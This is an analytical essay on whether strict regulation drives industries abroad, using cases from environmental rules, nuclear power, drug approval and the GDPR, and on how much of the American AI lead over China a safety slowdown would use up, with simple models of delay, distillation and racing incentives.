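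Moving a factory abroad is harder than moving it to the next county, and studies of trade between countries mostly find that environmental rules have small effects. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed more than 100 studies and found little evidence that environmental rules had done much harm to American competitiveness. Complying with federal rules accounted for only about 2 percent of the average manufacturer's production costs, and other rich countries had similar rules. Multinational companies were also reluctant to build substandard plants abroad, especially after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. However, only two of the studies accounted for differences in delay and litigation.

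In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the much larger body of research published since and reached the same conclusion with more confidence. In their own study of 42 countries, a 10 percent wider gap in energy prices between two countries raised imports by only 0.2 percent. The costs of transport, labor and raw materials mattered far more, as did the money already sunk in existing plants. The effects were larger in a few energy-intensive industries that couldn't easily pass on their costs.

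These averages include many factories that could hardly move. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a 2005 study by Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier, which found that pollution havens are hard to detect in capital-intensive industries and easier in "footloose" ones, whose plants are cheap to relocate. A company that has paid for a plant will usually keep running it under stricter rules, but it can build the next one elsewhere.

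Investment does seem to move more readily than trade. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on carbon markets, in which companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The evidence from three studies of trade in goods showed no significant effect. Four studies of investment together showed a significant shift towards places without a carbon market, and two of them found a stronger shift in industries that can relocate easily. Even China's pilot schemes, where a permit cost only about $5 a tonne, appear to have moved some investment. But four studies are not many, and some count only new subsidiaries, not the money invested or the goods produced.

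Researchers still disagree about whether Europe's carbon market, the oldest large one, pushed polluting activity abroad. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, estimated that it cut regulated manufacturers' emissions by 14–16 percent without shrinking their business or sending work to unregulated firms. An earlier version describes the data as covering almost 4,000 French manufacturers, so the result may not hold for all of Europe. Most of the market's early permits were also free to the industries most exposed to foreign competition, which made the rule cheaper than it looked. A separate analysis published by VoxEU found that heavily polluting activity grew outside the EU as regulated emissions fell inside it. This analysis compares industries and regions instead of individual firms, so it can detect market-wide effects but is less able to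 rule out other reasons for the growth abroad.

### When the work did move

Car battery recycling is a clear example of a pollution haven. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on airborne lead to a tenth of the previous level, while Mexico kept its old limit. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) found that American exports of used batteries to Mexico, which had been flat for years, quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243 percent between 2008 and 2013, but fell slightly in similar industries.

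The rule improved the air around American plants, but it also moved pollution to Mexico, where it harmed people living near recycling plants. Among babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican plant, the share with low birth weight rose by about two percentage points from 9.5 percent, compared with babies born slightly farther away.

Compliance did not look very expensive, at an estimated $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants combined, or about $700,000 each. But used batteries are easy to truck across a border, Mexico already had recyclers, and the lead they recovered was as good as American lead. The study covers one small industry, with only 15 American plants in 2007, so it is mainly useful for showing that an average near zero can hide a large shift.

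### Porter's claim that rules help

The economist Michael Porter has argued that strict environmental rules can make firms more competitive by prompting them to find better ways of working. The weak version of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that well-designed rules lead firms to innovate, and the strong version is that these innovations often save or earn firms more than the rules cost.

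Evidence supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that environmental regulation can encourage innovation. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a finding that Europe's carbon market increased regulated companies' innovation in low-carbon technology by 30 percent relative to similar companies. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and also found that regulation generally encourages green innovation. However, some of this innovation may replace other research. When fuel prices rose, carmakers worked more on electric and hybrid cars, but almost entirely by working less on combustion engines.

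Evidence for the strong version is much weaker. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications, and the most common result was no statistically significant effect in either direction. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for individual firms. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version, since a country can gain from new firms and technologies even if the regulated firms lose. The pattern could also arise because richer, faster-growing places adopt stricter rules.

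Porter and Claas van der Linde also proposed that a country could gain a first-mover advantage by regulating early, since its firms would already have the technology to comply when other countries followed. Dechezleprêtre and Sato knew of no study that had tested whether such a lead lasts. Environmental policy therefore offers little evidence that early AI regulation would make a country the leader in safe AI.

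### Nuclear power

Nuclear power gives opponents of regulation a much stronger case. American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the think tank IFP. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Regulators kept revising their requirements while plants were under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out and replace finished work.

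Reactor costs began rising before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, although many accounts blame the reaction to that accident for the increase. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) studied seven countries that had built 58 percent of the world's reactors and found that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. The accident may still have made the trend much worse. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* attributes the steepest cost increases to the delays that followed.

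Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of regulation from other causes. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) provides costs for 349 reactors. In France, where a single state-owned utility built long series of similar reactors, costs rose much more slowly than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. France and South Korea both had safety regulators, so safety rules don't inevitably raise costs as much as they rose in the United States.

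These comparisons use overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if the owner could build it in one night and pay no interest. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that this leaves out a large part of the real cost, and they also dispute the French data. Interest is especially important for estimating the cost of delay. At 8 percent interest, a plant with an overnight cost of $5 billion, spent evenly over the construction period, costs about $6.1 billion if it takes five years to build and $9.7 billion if it takes 15. The South Korean figures are also in doubt because no independent body has checked them.

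Project management explains part of the difference. American utilities ordered many different designs and often started building before engineers had finished the drawings. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel, who analysed French and American reactors in 2015, found that experience lowered costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. More than half of the increase in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses other than reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Regulation may have caused some of that increase, because inspections and paperwork also require supervisors.

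Lost experience became a larger problem later. When builders started two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, American companies had hardly built any for thirty years. Under a new licensing process, regulators approved the design before construction instead of revising it along the way. IFP nevertheless puts the overnight cost, which excludes financing, at about $8,000 per kilowatt, and the total at nearly twice that.

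The United States still operates more reactors than any other country, but it no longer leads in building them. According to the International Energy Agency, 48 of the 52 reactors begun worldwide between 2017 and 2024 were of Chinese or Russian design. Slower growth in electricity demand and cheap natural gas also discouraged American utilities from ordering more. Nobody has convincingly measured how much regulation contributed. The most likely explanation is that unpredictable rules helped stop construction, and the industry then lost the skills it needed to build cheaply again.

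### Medicines

Drug approval is slower and more expensive than any test that AI developers now face, but the United States has kept its lead in medicines. The modern American system dates from 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Congress acted after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had held up the application to sell it in the United States.

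Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 US drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. He compared the years after 1962 with what earlier trends would have predicted, so anything else that made discoveries scarcer would look like an effect of the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas used Britain as a comparison in 1978. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the decline therefore had causes shared by both countries, although Britain wasn't an unregulated control because it had introduced its own safety reviews after thalidomide.

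There is also evidence on the effects of faster approval. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Review times roughly halved. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took at most 56,000. The second figure omits harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to develop safety problems later, though the FDA disputed this. Much of the speedup came from hiring reviewers rather than lowering the standard, which suggests that a regulator's staffing can matter as much as its rules.

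Strict drug approval hasn't driven companies out of the United States, because they can't avoid it by moving. A Swiss or Indian company needs the FDA's permission to sell in the world's most valuable drug market, just as an American one does. Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found that, of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64 percent reached the American market first. In 1990 the industry spent more on research in Europe than in the United States, but the United States later overtook Europe. High American prices and generous public funding for biology, rather than the FDA, were probably the main causes, but the FDA's standards didn't prevent the shift.

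Rules on research have a different effect, because companies can do their research in one country and sell in another. Australia lets many early trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. Foreign biotechnology companies run trials there to start sooner and to collect a generous tax refund. They can then submit the results to the FDA, so they don't have to give up American sales.

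### Data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest digital precedent for AI rules. It took effect in May 2018 and limits how organisations collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. It covers companies based in the EU and foreign companies that sell to people there or track their behaviour.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a market model, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy. Since most apps are available in Europe, the study had no unaffected group for comparison. Google was also changing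 its store rules during this period. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some of the apps that were never released might have become successful.

Investors also seem to have become more cautious. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found in 2021 that the monthly number of venture-capital deals for EU technology companies fell by about a quarter relative to the United States, with the youngest companies among the hardest hit. This comparison has the same weakness as Greenstone's, since it double-counts deals that moved from Europe to America. The study also covers only the period just after the law took effect, when companies were least certain what it required.

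Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to study how the GDPR changed companies' use of data. After the law took effect, EU companies came to store 26 percent less data than comparable American companies and to process 15 percent less, as if the law had made data about 20 percent more expensive. Some of this reduction was intended, since the law bars companies from keeping personal data they don't need. The records can't be used to measure how much useful innovation was also lost.

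The GDPR also helped the largest companies, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They mostly dropped small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. Websites may have waited to see how regulators would act before taking small suppliers back.

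These American giants gained ground under a European law, so a strict rule does not necessarily favour domestic companies, even when it applies to everyone. In 2022, Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies around the world by how much they relied on European customers. Profits fell by about 8 percent at the exposed companies and by nearly twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies suffered no significant loss. European start-ups are usually small and sell mostly in Europe, so compliance is a heavier burden for them than for a foreign giant that can spread the cost across its worldwide business.

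### Is regulation why Europe fell behind?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's weakness in technology has causes other than digital regulation. A European start-up faces different languages, laws and tax systems in each country, so it can't expand across the continent as easily as an American one can across the United States. It also has access to less venture capital, and harsh bankruptcy laws make failure more costly. The United States has been better at attracting skilled immigrants, including many founders of its leading companies.

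The timing supports Bradford, since Amazon, Google and Facebook were already dominant when the GDPR took effect in 2018, and all three have prospered in Europe under European rules. But it is weaker evidence about companies founded since then, and Europe had an earlier data-protection law from 1995.

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, gave regulation more of the blame in his 2024 report to the European Commission on competitiveness. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He objected in particular that limits on data make it harder to assemble the large datasets needed to train AI. But he also emphasised the shortage of capital and the divided market, so he and Bradford agree on much of the diagnosis.

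They disagree partly about what counts as regulation. When 27 countries interpret one law differently, a company pays for both the law and the divided market. The GDPR studies give good evidence that the law hurt small firms and new entrants, but it can't explain a gap in technology that was already wide before it took effect in 2018. Repealing it also wouldn't give Europe investors willing to risk billions on a new company.

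### When rules move an industry

Who gains from a rule depends a great deal on whether it applies to production or to sale. Suppose a home company and a foreign company both sell in both countries, and the home government introduces a rule that costs $10 per unit:

| | Home company's extra cost | Foreign company's extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on production, units sold at home | $10 | $0 |
| Rule on production, units sold abroad | $10 | $0 |
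| Rule on sale, units sold at home | $10 | $10 |
| Rule on sale, units sold abroad | $0 | $0 |

A rule on how goods are made puts domestic companies at a disadvantage in every market, as the American lead limit did to battery recyclers. A rule on what can be sold treats domestic and foreign companies alike in each market, although a fixed cost still weighs more on smaller companies. Governments can also convert the first kind of rule into the second, as the EU now does by charging importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, charges like this reduced the share of emissions that moved abroad by about eight percentage points.

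A production rule does less damage if companies can't easily move or if rivals follow the same rule. One model in that review predicted that emissions equal to 28 percent of Europe's cuts would reappear elsewhere through lost competitiveness if Europe acted alone, but only 3 percent if China joined it.

Companies can plan for a strict rule more easily than for one that keeps changing. Drug companies know roughly what evidence the FDA will want years before they apply, whereas American nuclear builders sometimes learned of new requirements after pouring the concrete. A rule is also likely to drive companies elsewhere only if its cost is large relative to the other factors in choosing a location, and the cost of pollution control rarely was.

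AI rules include both kinds. The EU AI Act's duties apply to any model placed on the European market, wherever it was trained, so Chinese and American developers that sell there have the same duties. A compulsory wait before American developers use a new model in their own research would be a rule on production, and it would bind only American developers unless other countries adopted it. Testing before release therefore resembles drug approval, while a slowdown imposed by one country is more like the lead limit. The comparison with drug approval is weaker for models that anyone can download, because a government can't stop them at the border.

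The main fear in AI is lost time rather than relocation, and studies of factory closures and trade flows were not designed to measure lost time. Nuclear power and medicines are closer comparisons because delay was a large part of the regulatory burden in both, but only the nuclear builders lost their lead.

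## How much of the American lead over China a slowdown would use up

If the United States slowed its AI development, how much of its lead over China it would lose would depend on the size of that lead and how much China's progress relied on American work. People disagree about the size of the lead partly because they measure different things. American models are several months ahead of Chinese ones and Nvidia's chips are years ahead of Huawei's, but Chinese models are very popular with programmers who want a cheap model.

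### Months between the best models

The American lead is usually measured by how long ago an American model first performed as well as China's best model does now. The research group Epoch AI calculates this from an index that combines many tests. In its data from 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

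Some newer estimates of the gap cover only open-weight models, which is how most Chinese developers release their best work. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports one from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites another from Mozilla. The Institute for Progress and Amodei have estimated the gap for Chinese models in general.

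| Who made the estimate | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 3–6 months |
| Institute for Progress | Autumn 2026 | About 6.5 months |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6–12 months |

The lead seems to have shrunk in the summer of 2026 and grown again in the autumn. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) put the gap at a few weeks. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's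 Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could reach nine months, though recent changes to the index account for a little of the difference in scores.

The American lead looks small just after a Chinese release and large just after an American one, so the date of measurement matters a great deal. Comparisons based on release dates also leave out models that companies haven't released. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. But China has unreleased models too. A security consultant quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* thinks the real gap could be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest.

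The gap nearly disappears in user surveys. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Stanford report that put it at 2.7 percent in March 2026, when the best American model had 1,503 points on the Arena ranking and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the chess rating formula used for these rankings, people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Someone comparing two answers to an everyday question may not notice a difference that determines whether an AI agent can finish a week of programming.

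### Computing, chips and customers

The gap in computing is much wider. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The main limit is chips rather than electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* notes that Nvidia's newest chips are about two and a half times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would do about 40 percent of the work.

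Comparing two sites could mislead if China spreads its chips more widely, but the figures for chip production also show a large gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI also estimates just under 4 percent for 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

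But China does not have to rely on Huawei. ServerNews reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China can already use 4.6 million H100s' worth of computing, counting imports, smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The institute expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it on American-designed chips. These totals are rough because smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth by the end of 2025.

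The size of the American lead in adoption depends on whether one counts use or money. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the most popular models in 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. People who use such a service are probably more sensitive to price than most. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

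### Why so much computing buys so few months

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress calculates from past trends that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds only about three months to the lead. Distillation then cuts the lead roughly in half, to the 6.5 months in the table.

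A country with few chips can also concentrate them on one good model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls affect a single training run less than they affect a whole industry. China's shortage should therefore limit its best model less than it limits how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers its companies can serve.

### Turning a delay into lost lead

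Suppose both countries normally advance at the same speed. Let L be the American lead in months, d the length of an American delay, and s the share of China's progress that depends on American progress. During the delay, China keeps advancing at (1 − s) of its usual speed, so:

lead remaining = L − (1 − s) × d

With a nine-month lead, a three-month delay and an s of 0.5, China gains one and a half months and the United States keeps seven and a half. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the result depends heavily on s:

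| Share of China's progress that depends on America's (s) | Lead left after a 3-month delay | Lead left after a 12-month delay | Delay that uses up the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | None; China is 3 months ahead | 9 months |
| 0.25 | 6.75 months | 0 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 7.5 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| 0.75 | 8.25 months | 6 months | 36 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 9 months | Never |

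The Institute for Progress's figures imply an s of 0.5 if copying always halves the lead the United States would otherwise have. Without copying, China would be 13 months behind, and copying cuts this to 6.5. After a three-month American delay, China would be 10 months behind without copying and five months behind with it. The United States would therefore lose 1.5 months of its lead, half the length of the delay.

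Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a research group in Washington, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more than this from staying close behind, because distillation is only one way its developers learn from American companies. It compares the Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

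On these figures, the United States would still lead China after a delay of a few months, but not after one of a few years. Forecasters expect that waiting 60–90 days before using each new model in research would put off full automation of that research by about two months. This would shorten the lead by about one month. A year's delay would reduce a lead of 6.5 months to about two weeks. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, so he would need either a larger lead or a Chinese slowdown.

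Amodei uses a stricter rule. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". That is true if s is zero, but if s is 0.5, democracies can slow down by up to twice their lead without falling behind.

In this model, blocking distillation would enlarge the American lead but would not change how long a delay it would take to use it up. The lead would rise to 13 months and s would fall to zero, so a 13-month delay would still eliminate it. After a shorter delay, the United States would keep a larger lead than it would with distillation, for example 10 months instead of five after a three-month delay.

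The formula works badly for very short delays, because Chinese developers can keep learning from models that are already on sale. Until they run short of new material, the lead might shrink by almost the full length of the delay. The formula also fails if a company withholds a finished model but continues its research, since this slows Chinese imitators more than the company. According to ChinaTalk, such a delay might even widen the true gap.

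Chinese companies could also become less dependent on American ones. In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. ByteDance has fallen behind as a result, but an American pause would now slow it less than it would slow its competitors. A long pause might persuade other companies to stop distilling too.

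China's supply of chips would also change over several years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. It still expects Huawei's chips to be three or four years behind until at least 2030.

### Durable leads and fragile leads

The more easily a lead disappears, the less a country gains by protecting it. This is a problem for opponents of slowing AI, who often describe the American lead as both valuable and easily lost. David Sacks, for example, put it at "only six to nine months" and concluded that "every month counts", in remarks quoted by 80,000 Hours.

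In the worst case, China doesn't slow at all and a three-month delay cuts a nine-month American lead to six. If leads in AI last, the United States will be six months ahead instead of nine for years, which is a real loss but still leaves it in front. If knowledge leaks so fast that any lead halves every year, the loss halves too, to six weeks after one year and about three weeks after two, because China would soon have made up most of those three months even without the delay.

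An opponent of a slowdown who claims great urgency has to explain why the United States could lose its lead quickly but not win it back. So far the gap has narrowed and then widened again. Kimi K3 closed most of it in July, by some accounts, and American companies had reopened it by November.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that there is no finish line at which one country wins. Going faster can even help the follower. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography, where success depends on factories and skills that are hard to write down.

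The United States leads China in both AI models and chips. The lead in models is fragile, while the lead in chips depends on manufacturing that rivals find hard to copy. A pause in training would use up some of the lead in models but leave the lead in chips almost untouched. When the pause ended, American developers would still have far more computing power than their Chinese competitors and could probably regain some of the lost ground.

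Anthropic agrees that the competition has no finish line but argues that an advantage in computing produces better methods and so grows into a durable lead in AI, especially as AI does more of the research.

### A short lead at a critical moment

Someone could avoid the tension by arguing that leads are fragile now but will become permanent once AI reaches some threshold. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration imposed export controls partly because of a similar belief, that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance.

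A modest delay matters only in certain cases. Suppose the leader needs W months of exclusive use to make its advantage permanent. If a delay cuts the American lead from nine months to seven and a half, it changes the outcome only when W lies between those two numbers. If W is five months, the United States has enough time even with the delay, and if W is 12, it has too little even without one. Nobody knows W, but if it were equally likely to be anything from zero to 24 months, the delay would reduce the chance of lasting American dominance by about six percentage points. Whether that reduction is worth accepting depends on how much the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A delay long enough to put China ahead would be much worse, because China could then make its own advantage permanent.

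It is also unclear how a lead of several months would become permanent. Arbel and Tokson think self-improving AI is the most plausible way, but they expect diminishing returns and think competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. They wrote in May 2026, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, so rapid improvement now looks more likely than they suggested. Their point about competitors still holds, because several developers may reach self-improvement within months of each other.

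A country could also try to make its lead permanent by force. Arbel and Tokson argue that it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten the rival with annihilation. Many of China's nuclear weapons systems are not connected to networks, so a cyberattack could not easily disarm them. A country that feared such an attack might strike first.

How long a military lead lasts depends on how quickly armed forces can use new AI. Anthropic expects them to put new capabilities into service in "weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. The Cipher Brief also expects armed forces to need years.

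Cybersecurity may be the best example of why a few months' lead matters, because a model that finds software flaws is useful immediately. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, it might have helped its government find the same flaws before anyone fixed them. But this advantage lasts only until others have a similar model.

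The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the United States will have the upper hand if AI begins to improve itself rapidly in the next few years, but that China will be in a strong position if this happens in the 2030s. A slowdown of several years could therefore delay this rapid improvement until China is in a stronger position.

### Export controls compared with safety rules

Decisions about selling chips can affect the lead more than most safety rules do. CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, estimated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so these exports would increase the computing power China can use now by about two-thirds. If each doubling of computing power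 equals about three months of progress, the exports would help China as much as an American delay of a little over two months. Moving 2 percent of a developer's computing power to safety would delay it by only a few days.

The Trump administration has been less consistent about chips than about regulation. Since January it has been willing to consider applications to sell H200s to China, subject to security conditions. More recently it tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI postponed releases because it could not get enough computing power. If the administration thought every month of the lead was vital, it would have little reason to allow large exports of H200s, unless it expected to gain something else from the sales.

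Ding warns that export controls may speed up China's efforts to build an independent chip industry, which would matter a great deal if AI takes ten years or more to transform economies. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing will require its own agencies and industries to buy Chinese chips in any case, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing domestic ones. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that chip independence is still far off. Ding also points out that stricter controls make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

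### Anthropic's plan and its critics

Anthropic wants both a larger lead and a slower pace. In September, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
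2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

The first step should use up hardly any of the lead. The second would use it up at roughly the rates calculated above, unless the third led China to slow down too.

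Anthropic hopes to enlarge the lead first, and its May paper explains how. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, restricted China's use of foreign data centres and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the other, the United States has left these gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. Anthropic thinks China would be more willing to discuss safety if the United States had a large lead, and that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing.

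Even with the larger lead, the United States could not slow down indefinitely. In the first 2028 scenario, China could no longer copy much, so s would be close to zero. A one-year slowdown would then use up between half and all of the lead.

Ding accuses Anthropic of dogma. He notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, whereas the new paper expects it by 2028, again about two years away. He also rejects the choice between an American and a Chinese AI system as false because the two industries are so entangled. The American search company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a Moonshot model. He is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. Ding is persuasive about how slowly institutions change, but he says little about what would happen if AI started to improve itself quickly.

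Qian criticizes the plan to get ahead first and slow down later. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She fears that the required lead will keep growing because Americans treat every Chinese strength as a threat, including some that have little effect on frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the surplus into AI without more chips. Chinese researchers also haven't left American institutions en masse. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

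The administration has not said how large a lead would be enough either. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and makes dominance the goal. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a view that would give a government no reason to slow down, however large its lead.

### How China has responded

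Chinese official media and scholars have mostly treated American warnings as attempts to hold China back. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) argues that a technology company should not be advising Washington on how to contain China. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft.

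The dispute escalated in the summer, when Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to Trump, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model and obtaining banned Nvidia chips. In late July, Beijing denounced American "hegemony" in AI, accused American companies of copying Chinese models and threatened to retaliate through trade. But when Trump said he wanted to discuss AI with President Xi Jinping, China's foreign ministry said it was ready to cooperate.

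The Chinese government has its own reasons to fear AI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that it could endanger the country's political system, spread rumours through faked videos and help attackers find weaknesses in software. He named Claude and GPT as examples of models that could help attackers in this way. These worries could lead Beijing to regulate AI more strictly, but because they are largely about hostile people using AI against the state, they give China little reason to slow its own developers while it is behind.

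## What models of racing say about one-sided and shared restraint

Part of the case for slowing is that racing makes competitors careless, which endangers them all. In formal models of racing, this happens because a developer that speeds up keeps the gain but bears only part of the added danger.

Suppose three AI companies are worth $300 billion each. If one of them speeds up, it takes $5 billion of business from the other two, but it also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would make all three worthless. Its expected loss from the added danger is $3 billion, so it comes out $2 billion ahead. The other two have the same incentive. Once all three have sped up, each has lost as much business as it won, and the added danger gives each an expected loss of about $9 billion. All three would have been better off staying slow, even before counting the harm to everyone else.

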